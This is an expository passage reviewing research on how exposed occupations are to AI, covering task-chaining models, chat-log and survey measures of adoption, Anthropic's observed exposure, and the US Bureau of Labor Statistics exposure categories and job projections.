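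The machine's quality also matters. If it did the first task with a quality of 0.3, output would fall to 0.71, and the firm would do better to leave the task to the worker. Output rises only if the machine's quality is above about 0.42. If the rater thought the task exposed, the exposure score would be the same whether the machine's quality was above or below that level.

The size of these gains depends on the assumption that more time always means better work. A paralegal who spends twice as long on a client meeting may not make it twice as good. If extra time didn't improve the remaining tasks at all, output per case would stay at 1. The firm could then gain only by giving the worker more cases or employing fewer workers.

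Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can also limit how much a job produces. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time a programmer needs for a software release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.30

Coding is 180% faster, but releases rise by only 30%, so a prediction of output based on coding speed alone would be far too high.

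The number of tasks in a job matters too. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that a firm gains most from automating a task when it is the last one that needs a worker, because the firm then saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure but do many different things. The argument is plausible but hard to apply to O*NET, where the number of tasks depends partly on how finely the list divides the work. Truck drivers also inspect vehicles, secure loads and keep records, and somebody would still have to do these tasks if the truck drove itself.

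### Chains of neighbouring tasks

The order of tasks can change which ones a firm gives to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who finds data, analyses it and writes a report. If AI does only the writing, the scientist has to check the report. If AI does all three steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, the scientist may still check only the report.

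In their model, AI succeeds at each step with some probability, and the worker has it try again until the result is right. The expected time for a chain is

time to check the last step / (product of the success probabilities of all its steps)

They give an example with three steps, in arbitrary units of time:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
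|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm picks the quicker method for each step separately, it does the first two by hand and the third with AI, for a total time of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI usually fails at it, because having a person do that step would break the chain. A rubric that rated each step separately would probably label the second step E0.

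The saving depends on how easily the worker can spot a mistake. This chain succeeds only about 26% of the time, so the worker rejects roughly three results for each one they accept. In the model, the worker always recognises a bad result, and checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. In practice, a report can read well even when its analysis is wrong. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still save time if each extra step added a little checking, but not if that checking took as much work as the step itself.

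The order of the steps can also change how long a workflow takes. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does everything by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. A weighted sum gives both workflows the same score.

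To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined human exposure ratings with records of the tasks that people give to Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model order them. They also used a catalogue of business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in sequence. Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with equal shares of exposed steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were more scattered.

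Neighbouring steps often involve similar work, such as drafting and then editing, so some clustering would occur even without chains. Comparing similar steps in different workflows gives better evidence because it partly rules out this explanation. But records of Claude use show which tasks people bring to it, not whether it does several of them in a row without a check.

### Which tasks AI takes over

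Two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks with opposite results for pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: workers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: workers | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
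| Inventory clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept tasks that required training, such as resolving discrepancies. Fewer people could do the remaining job, so pay rose. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required some training, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. More people could do that job, so employment grew and pay fell.

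Autor and Thompson tested this explanation on 303 American occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by the wording of its description, on the theory that experts use uncommon words that belong to a particular field. They then matched the task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared or been added. In occupations whose remaining and new tasks required more expertise, pay rose relative to other occupations and employment fell. Employment rose in occupations where the number of tasks grew.

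Changes in demand could explain some of the employment results. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Online shopping also created a lot of warehouse work. But growing demand alone should have raised inventory clerks' pay. Their pay fell instead, which supports the idea that the job had become open to more people.

The same task can be expert work in one job and routine work in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which requires little of a professor's expertise but is among the most expert tasks of an editorial assistant. AI that proofreads could therefore raise the value of the professor's remaining work and lower the value of the assistant's. An exposure score would add the same rating for proofreading to both jobs.

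This reasoning assumes that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that firms may divide the work differently, even when AI automates nothing. For example, if AI makes it easier for a colleague to pick up a half-finished case, a law firm can split work that one person used to do. A firm may also keep its senior job and abolish the junior one that supplied it with routine work. Such redesign can bias estimates of the effects of exposure, and Gans finds that the bias can go in either direction.

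### Average and concentrated exposure

Suppose two jobs each have five equally large tasks. AI could do 40% of the work in every task of the first job, and all of two tasks but none of the other three in the second. Both jobs have an average exposure of 0.4, but only the second worker could shift time to tasks that AI can't do at all. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic switchboard, which replaced telephone operators, with software that files academics' expense reports and leaves them more time for research.

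Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues measured both properties in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025). They used the résumés of employees who build AI systems to find out what each firm used AI for, then compared the descriptions of those uses with O*NET's tasks. Their measure of an occupation's exposure therefore differs between firms and reflects the AI each firm had adopted rather than what AI could do in principle.

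When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. If an occupation were one standard deviation higher on both, its share would fall by about 7%, roughly half the drop expected from average exposure alone.

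Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. To address this, Hampole and colleagues relied on firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If those universities began to produce more AI graduates, a firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. This makes a causal interpretation more credible. However, the data end in 2023, so they mostly concern AI from before ChatGPT, and they miss firms that bought AI systems rather than building their own.

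Concentration in this sense does not depend on the order of tasks. Two exposed tasks might come one after the other, so that AI can do them as a chain, or at opposite ends of a project. A fuller score would record how many tasks are exposed and where they come in the work.

### The IMF's complementarity adjustment

*Gen-AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), gives each occupation a single exposure score, based on the Felten index, and a second score for how likely AI is to help workers rather than replace them. The second score, called potential complementarity, combines O*NET's ratings of working conditions with the amount of training a job requires. It is higher for jobs with more face-to-face contact, more responsibility for other people and more serious consequences of mistakes.

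Judges and clerical workers, for example, both have high exposure because they work with text. But judges have high complementarity, since most societies want a person to answer for a verdict, while clerical workers have low complementarity. The adjustment multiplies the exposure score by a factor that falls as complementarity rises. A job with an exposure of 0.8 would have an adjusted score of 0.76 if its factor were 0.95, and 0.56 if its factor were 0.7.

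The IMF also groups occupations by whether they score above or below the median on exposure and on complementarity. About 60% of workers in advanced economies are in highly exposed occupations, and roughly half of those workers are in occupations with high complementarity. Because the dividing line is the median, half of all occupations will count as having high complementarity whatever AI can do.

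The adjustment is useful because two jobs with the same exposure can have very different prospects. But it mostly captures reasons why people might insist on a human worker, and laws or customs can change those reasons even if the technology stays the same. It doesn't measure whether the tasks in a job depend on one another, as they do in the O-ring model. High complementarity also doesn't protect the number of jobs, which still depends on demand for the work.

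## Measuring where AI is actually used

Task ratings are judgements about what AI could do, however researchers combine them. To find out what people actually do with AI, researchers survey workers or use records from companies that run chatbots.

### From a chat to a task

Chat records don't normally state the user's occupation, so researchers use a language model to match each conversation to the O*NET task that fits it best. A task's share of use is the percentage of conversations matched to it. Researchers can then add up the shares of an occupation's tasks. If 0.4% of conversations match summarising case records, 0.2% match preparing affidavits and no other occupation has these tasks, paralegals account for 0.6% of use.

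Companies differ in the unit of AI use they classify. Anthropic assigns each whole conversation with Claude to an O*NET task. According to Bick and colleagues, OpenAI assigns each ChatGPT message to one of O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, using the previous ten messages as context. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and, when a conversation matched several activities, split its weight equally among them. It also scored the user's goal separately from the AI's action. For example, someone who asks how to fix a printer wants to repair equipment, while the chatbot gives instructions.

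The unit of counting matters because sessions vary greatly in length. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool that works more independently, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Counting messages would give the chat 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

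In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined usage records with the 2023 exposure ratings in a measure they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula for a task's score:

r = A × B × α

A is 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the task's 2023 rating is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The factor α ranges from 0.5, if Claude only helps users with the task, to 1, if they hand it over completely. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the estimated working time spent on each task.

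Suppose a job has four tasks that take equal time. Users always have Claude do the first task for them, so it scores 1. They only ever get help with the second, so it scores 0.5. The third scores 0 because it has only 80 recorded uses. The fourth has 500 uses but also scores 0 because its 2023 rating is zero. The job's observed exposure is 1.5 / 4, or about 38%.

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, compared with 94% under the 2023 ratings. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

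The threshold is 100 uses, only about 0.0025% of the records, so there must be roughly four million records. A task with 100 uses counts as much as one with a million, so observed exposure shows how much of a job somebody has brought to Claude, but not how many people in that job use AI.

The measure is also a poor check on the 2023 ratings, B, because a task that the raters thought unexposed scores zero however often people use Claude for it. The two measures will therefore agree partly by construction. The unfiltered records are better evidence. In them, 97% of Claude use was for tasks rated at least 0.5, so the filter discards little.

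### What a share of chats measures

Even with perfect classification, a task's share of chats doesn't show how likely workers are to use AI for it. Bick and colleagues split the number of chats about a task, C, into three parts:

C = ω × a × n

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the proportion of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats they need each time.

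Suppose one task makes up 10% of all work, 20% of the workers who do it use AI, and they need one chat each time. Another makes up 2% of work, half of its workers use AI, and they need four chats each time. The relative number of chats is 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.02 for the first task and 0.02 × 0.50 × 4 = 0.04 for the second. The second task gets twice as many chats, although AI assists the first one twice as often.

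One chatbot's users may also differ from the workforce. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, Anthropic found that roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Researchers can't correct for this with chat records alone because the records contain nothing about people who don't use the product.

### Ten tasks for each worker

Bick and colleagues asked workers about their AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Four waves, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026, covered nearly 14,000 workers. The survey identified each worker's occupation and listed its ten most important detailed work activities according to O*NET. Respondents ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the activities it regularly helped with. Dividing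 the number of workers who use AI for an activity by the number who do that activity gives an adoption rate, which can't be calculated from chat records.

The panel isn't a random sample, but Bick and colleagues weighted it to match official statistics. Adoption rates by task were also fairly stable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 between November 2025 and the other waves. The survey leaves out tasks below an occupation's top ten, and workers may not notice AI built into other software, so the researchers treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

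The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but more than 70% of workers use it in only 16% of occupations. Fewer than 3% of tasks have adoption rates above 50%, and no task has a rate above 70%.

The highest rates were for reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and designing integrated computer systems (60%). Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or record service and repair activities. The zero for recording service and repair activities is surprising, because keeping records is mostly writing, but it may reflect a small sample. A task needed only 20 observations to be included, and if 10% of workers used AI for it,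 a random sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

### How well exposure scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with six exposure scores. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score explains. "Credit" refers to tasks rated in 2023 as needing further software.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
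| Felten index | 53% | – |
| 2023 ratings, full credit | 50% | 44% |
| 2023 ratings, half credit | 40% | 34% |
| Webb's AI patents | 23% | – |
| 2023 ratings, no credit | 5% | 7% |
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues find that measures of AI exposure explain 5% to 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, excluding suitability for machine learning, which explains almost nothing. The Felten index explains the most, probably because it separates office work from manual work, which is a strong predictor of who uses a chatbot.

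Of the 2023 ratings, the version with full credit predicts use best by far. One reason may be that some of the imagined software now exists. Another is that the labels did not reliably identify which tasks a model could speed up by itself.

The scores are much less useful for predicting whether an individual uses AI. A worker's occupation explains about 18% of the variation in AI use, the Felten index about 9%, and the full-credit ratings about 8%. When Bick and colleagues looked at individual tasks, the task explained 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to only 13%, but allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%.

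Part of this tendency may come from experience. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early users may have been keener to begin with, so the researchers also looked at each worker's mix of tasks. Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones for which people often use it. A 10-point rise in AI use for the other tasks raises use for the given task by an estimated 5 to 7 points. This is better evidence of learning, although keen users may also seek out roles with such tasks.

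### Receptionists and repairers

Some occupations use AI far less or far more than the full-credit ratings predict:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
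| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical and administrative workers dominate the first group. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers often handle confidential data and follow fixed procedures, and that some may have limited computer skills or little incentive to try AI. The task data support the idea that rules and liability limit AI use. Among workers who prescribe medical treatments or devices, only 5% use AI for that task, against a predicted 26%. Among those who check documents for accuracy or compliance, only 8% use AI to do it, against a predicted 28%. The data don't test the explanation about skills and incentives, and it fits operations research analysts badly. They presumably use computers well, but only 33% of them use AI, against a predicted 61%.

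The suggested explanation for the second group is that people with autonomy over how they work can look for uses that no rating anticipated. This is plausible for chief executives and teachers, but less convincing for laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% of whom reported using AI when the ratings predicted 21%. Occupations, like tasks, needed only 20 observations to be included. With a sample that small, the standard error of a 49% rate is about 11 percentage points, and the occupations with the largest gaps between reported and predicted use tend to be those with the largest sampling errors.

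Because it relies on workers' own reports, the survey could also miss the kind of AI use most likely to replace them. Customer service representatives are among the most exposed occupations on Anthropic's measure, yet fewer than a third of them say they use AI at work. Data entry keyers show a similar gap, with an observed exposure of 67% and an adoption rate of 27%. One reason is that the measures count different things, but another may be automation. Massenkoff and McCrory report that customer service tasks increasingly reach Claude through its API, which companies use to build the model into their own software. If that software answers a customer directly, no representative has used AI, so the survey would not count it.

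### Editing and other catch-all tasks

The survey and the three sets of chat records also disagree about which activities people use AI for. Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all AI use in the four sources and compared them:

| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
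| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The chat records agree much better on the order of the activities than on their shares, because a few activities account for a very large part of use. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages, "Design computer or information systems or applications" for 16.7% of Claude use, and "Gather information from physical or electronic sources" for 23.2% of Copilot use. The largest activity in the survey has a share of only 4.1%.

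Only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a separate activity. Many more people edit, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. By O*NET's definition, a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph is drafting a legal document. The classifier has only the paragraph and the request, so it is likely to choose the activity with "edit" in its name.

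Bick and colleagues give a similar example from their own profession. When an economics professor asks for help with data, the matching activity for the occupation is "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier that isn't given the user's job may instead assign an activity about analysing data to identify trends, which isn't on the list for that occupation.

The pattern of errors supports this diagnosis. Editing alone accounts for half of the total squared difference between the survey and the ChatGPT data. Across all three companies, chat records overstate a few generic activities and understate many specific ones. "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures" has the largest share in the survey but at most 0.2% in any of the chat records.

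Anthropic's survey suggests that the same thing happens to managers. They made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic concludes that managers use Claude for things other than management. That may be true, but the gap would also appear if managers were asking for spreadsheets to plan next year's staffing.

These errors carry over to occupations. If lawyers' and researchers' requests count as editing, editors will appear to use AI more than they do, and lawyers less. Bick and colleagues therefore think that occupational scores built from chat records, including Anthropic's, are likely to be inaccurate. The 100-use threshold limits the error from overcounted tasks, because chats beyond the first hundred don't raise a score. But it doesn't help when a specific task falls below 100 because its chats were counted under a generic one.

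The survey also isn't neutral, because it offers each worker a list of ten activities. A manager who mostly uses AI to edit can only tick the official activity that the editing serves. This helps in measuring which jobs AI is reaching, but the chat records may be more accurate about what AI is used for.

Misclassification between similar activities should matter less in broader groups. When Bick and colleagues combined the 332 activities into nine, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rose to 0.94, and the survey's correlations with them rose to 0.58 and 0.56. Copilot's correlations with the other sources stayed at 0.26 or below, so something other than such misclassification must explain the difference, perhaps its users or the way they reach it.

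### Work delegated to agents

Lee and colleagues studied the instruction files that people write for AI agents. Each file describes a recurring job, including when and how the agent should do it. Writing one suggests a stronger commitment to using AI than a chat, which shows only that someone asked for help once. The researchers started with 3.8 million files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, very short descriptions, files in other languages and files unrelated to work.

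They then measured how close in meaning each file's description is to each O*NET task. A task's score is its average similarity to all 888,000 files, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Computer programmers have the highest score, 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons the lowest, 0.041. The scores are meaningful only for comparing occupations.

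The scores have a rank correlation of 0.56 with the index of tasks that AI could learn through practice, 0.47 with the 2023 ratings and only 0.26 with Anthropic's observed exposure. Lee and colleagues infer that people write instructions only where the technology works reliably, because writing them takes effort, while a chat takes almost none. But more than half of occupations are tied at an observed exposure of zero, which alone would weaken the correlation. The scores also average over every file, so a task can score well because its wording resembles a lot of software documentation, even if nobody has delegated it.

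The scores rise with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay among those that require at least a master's degree. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether highly educated professionals are unable to write down their work as instructions or prefer not to. Hands-on medicine may be part of the explanation, since dentists, podiatrists and dermatologists are also among the lowest scorers.

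The sample is heavily skewed towards technically skilled early adopters who publish their work. It omits agents that companies keep private, which may do quite different jobs. A second collection of about 53,000 files from another site gave similar results, but its contributors are probably early adopters too. The files show that someone set up an agent, but not whether it ever ran or did the job properly.

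### Use as evidence of capability

Frequent use is good evidence that people expect AI to help with a task. It doesn't show that AI halves the time the task takes, which is what the 2023 ratings tried to estimate, or even that the result was any good. To measure success, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. The success rate was lower for tasks that would take a person longer. Anthropic then weighted each occupation's covered tasks by success and importance, which changed which jobs appeared most exposed. This comes closer to measuring capability than counting chats does, but Claude is grading its own work, and a transcript seldom shows whether a client accepted the brief or the program ran.

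An absence of use is much weaker evidence. The 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies as a task that a language model alone could speed up, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of people using Claude for it. Legal constraints or the need for particular software could explain that. Mouchel and colleagues point out that people may also use another company's model or a specialised product for a task, as many lawyers do.

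Anthropic's survey also asked Claude users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the 2023 ratings. The respondents were regular users, whose work probably suits AI better than their colleagues' work does, and they were estimating rather than testing. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. The experienced workers were also especially likely to mention building trust and managing people when asked what AI would never be able to do. O*NET's task statements describe these skills only in part, and chat records hardly capture them at all.

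## Which skills and jobs the scores place within AI's reach

Exposure measures differ on how much of a job AI can do, but they are fairly consistent on which broad kinds of work are most exposed. Across 756 occupations, Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's observed exposure. The two agree partly because Anthropic uses the 2023 ratings as a filter, but researchers using other methods also get similar rankings.

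### Where the rankings agree

Legal, computing, business and finance jobs usually rank near the top for AI exposure, while construction, cleaning and farm work rank near the bottom. In a study for the Upjohn Institute, a labour research organisation, Horrigan and Vasilauskas rated O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. Documentation, data analysis and scheduling were among the most exposed, while physical work, caregiving and face-to-face interaction ranked much lower. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026), the most exposed quarter includes nearly all legal, business and finance employment and about three-quarters of computing employment.

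Low exposure rankings are more dependable than high ones. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven exposure measures. The measures matched closely in rating plumbers as minimally exposed but differed more on jobs ranked near the top.

Mertens and colleagues (2026) checked the rankings against language models' work. They estimated the share of O*NET tasks in which a model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, then asked workers with relevant experience whether the models' answers to some of these tasks were good enough to use. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, multiplied that share by the share of answers judged good enough to estimate how much of each job family's work models could complete without human edits. The estimates ranged from 12% of tasks in construction and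 extraction to 52% in computing and mathematics. The resulting ranking of 22 job families had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from a version of the Felten index for language models.

Most of the difference between families came from the first step. The share of tasks in which a model could save time varied by a factor of five, while the share of acceptable answers varied only from 49.8% to 69%. The rankings therefore mostly reflect how much of the work a language model can attempt rather than how well it performs.

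Legal work is the main exception. Models could save time on 85% of legal tasks, but workers accepted only 49.8% of the answers, the lowest rate of any job family. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which ranks legal work tenth, compared with second in the Felten index. The test pooled 41 models released from 2023 to 2025, so it understates what the best models can do now.

Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* finds that women, people with a college education and people with a high income are more likely to work in highly exposed occupations. But its overall measure of exposure is only slightly correlated with earnings, and many clerical jobs are both highly exposed and poorly paid.

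### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations by AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five existing measures. Three are theoretical: the Felten index, the 2023 ratings, and ratings that Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues made by applying the 2023 rubric with GPT-3.5. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's AI applicability, use chat records.

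The bureau combines them in three steps:

1. It replaces each occupation's score on each measure with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that have a lower score.
2. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two ranks based on use.
3. A clustering algorithm uses these two medians to sort the occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

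Suppose an occupation's theoretical ranks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its ranks based on use are 0.7 and 0.5. The median theoretical rank is 0.8. The median rank based on use is 0.6, because the median of two numbers is their average.

The 2023 ratings come in six versions. Either humans or GPT-4 did the labeling, and tasks that AI could help with only through additional software get one of three amounts of credit. The bureau uses the median of the six ranks, so it doesn't have to choose one amount of credit. That choice can change the number of workers counted as highly exposed by tens of millions.

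The top category contains 206 occupations, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. That is about a quarter of the 831 the bureau sorted. The top category includes web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisors. Firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners are in the lowest category.

These categories are based on percentile ranks, so they only compare occupations with each other. If AI became twice as capable at every job, the categories would stay the same. An occupation can be rated "very high" even if AI can't do most of the job.

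The five measures are also less independent than they look. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the 2023 rubric, and Anthropic's filter also relies on it, so a mistake in the rubric could affect three of the five.

Ties are another weakness. More than half of occupations have an observed exposure of zero on Anthropic's measure, and they all get a percentile rank of 0 because no occupation scores lower. An occupation with the smallest positive score is above all of them, so its rank is more than 0.5. Because the bureau averages this rank with the Microsoft rank, going from zero to the smallest positive score raises an occupation's result for AI use by more than 0.25. A few recorded chats about one task could therefore move an occupation into a different category.

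The bureau warns that the categories don't forecast employment, wages, productivity, AI adoption or worker replacement. They don't distinguish automation from augmentation, and a low category doesn't mean a job is safe. The theoretical measures are also based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

### Customer service representatives and web developers

The bureau published the categories together with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. Two occupations in the top category have quite different prospects:

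| | Customer service representatives | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 2,666,000 | 87,400 |
| Projected jobs in 2035 | 2,524,100 | 90,600 |
| Change | −5.3% | Nearly +4% |
| Median annual pay in 2025 | $44,770 | $92,650 |
| Typical entry requirement | High school diploma | Bachelor's degree |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 141,800 customer service jobs, the third-largest decline in its *Occupations with the largest job declines*, after cashiers and general office clerks. In *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, which explains an earlier round of projections, the bureau expects chatbots to sort customers' problems and leave the harder ones to people. Each representative could then help more customers, so companies would need fewer representatives.

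In *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online shopping to increase demand for websites. AI may slow job growth by making developers more productive and letting people in other occupations do simple web work. The projected job growth of nearly 4% is close to the 3.5% average for all occupations and well below the 7.3% projected for computing and mathematical jobs as a group. So the bureau doesn't expect web developers to benefit from AI as much as some others in that group, such as data scientists, whose number it expects to grow by 34.6%.

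The difference between the two occupations fits a wider pattern. Horrigan and Vasilauskas divided the most exposed quarter of occupations by the education they usually require, and looked up the bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034:

| Usual entry requirement | Projected change in employment |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

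The Upjohn Institute suggests that AI may complement workers in some professions and take over more of the routine clerical work. This is plausible, but projections aren't evidence that it has happened. The bureau's staff used the Felten index, and later the 2023 ratings, to choose which occupations to research for AI effects. They then adjusted the projections based on their judgement of each occupation. The pattern in the table therefore partly reflects what the staff already believed about exposed jobs.

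AI is only one reason for the projected declines. The bureau expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% and of switchboard operators by 26%, but according to TechInformed, the bureau attributes these losses to automated phone systems.

All of these figures assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) says that AI could speed this up, but that the Bureau has no data on how the effects would differ between industries. It also warns that the Bureau's methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

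Customer service jobs have fallen much faster than projected. An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* put the number of jobs at 2,982,900 in 2022 and projected a 5% fall by 2032, to about 2,820,000. By 2025 there were 2,666,000, almost 11% fewer than in 2022, yet the new projection is again for a fall of about 5% over ten years. AI may not be the main cause of the decline since 2022, because companies can also cut these jobs by moving call centres abroad or getting customers to use websites.

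### Exposure on the skill network

Researchers can also ask which skills are most important in exposed jobs. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, compared O*NET's importance ratings for 35 skills with Anthropic's observed exposure across 744 occupations. These are some of the strongest correlations:

| Skill | Correlation with observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.46 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.37 |
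| Writing | +0.37 |
| Active listening | +0.34 |
| Troubleshooting | −0.40 |
| Operations monitoring | −0.40 |
| Operation and control | −0.46 |

Operation and control means running equipment or systems, and operations monitoring means watching gauges and dials to check that a machine works properly.

A correlation of 0.46 means the importance of programming accounts for about 21% of the variation in exposure. A few computing jobs may strongly affect this figure, because only 67 of the 756 occupations in Anthropic's data score above 0.30.

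The correlations describe jobs rather than AI's abilities. Active listening is important for customer service representatives, who are highly exposed, but that doesn't show Claude is a good listener. Jadhav and Danve tried to test ability directly by giving four language models 263 written tasks. The models scored highest on mathematics and programming and lowest on active listening and reading comprehension. However, the scoring rewarded long answers, so the models scored higher on hard tasks (61.0 out of 100) than on easy ones (53.2).

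Jadhav and Danve conclude that models tend to be worst at the skills that exposed jobs need most. This conclusion is affected by the scoring problem, and it also depends on a correlation of −0.20 across 35 skills, which is not statistically significant. The correlations between skills and exposure are more useful because they don't depend on the test.

Exposure seems to follow the main division in the skill network that Alabdulkareem and colleagues built. The four skills that correlate positively with exposure fit the social and cognitive side of the network, and the three that correlate negatively fit the sensory and physical side.

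Skills with high exposure occupy different positions in the network of dependencies. They include reading and writing, which are general skills that most workers share, and programming, a nested skill that takes years to learn.

Advanced skills don't necessarily protect a job from AI. Lawyers and programmers have highly exposed jobs, while plumbers don't.

Advanced skills may still help workers judge and correct what AI produces, as the low acceptance rate for legal answers suggests. That advantage would shrink as the answers improve. AI could also let less expert people do the work, which would reduce experts' extra pay. Licensing rules can limit the number of qualified people for a while, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that AI may help candidates pass licensing exams.

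Employers may also keep asking for an exposed skill. For *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, Hilman and Koltai (2026) collected job advertisements from ten countries and found that AI-related jobs consistently required the programming language Python and the database language SQL. They searched for advertisements that mentioned AI or data analysis, so technical skills were bound to be common. The result shows that people who build and run AI systems still need to program, but it doesn't show whether total demand for programmers is rising.

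### What the Iceberg Index counts

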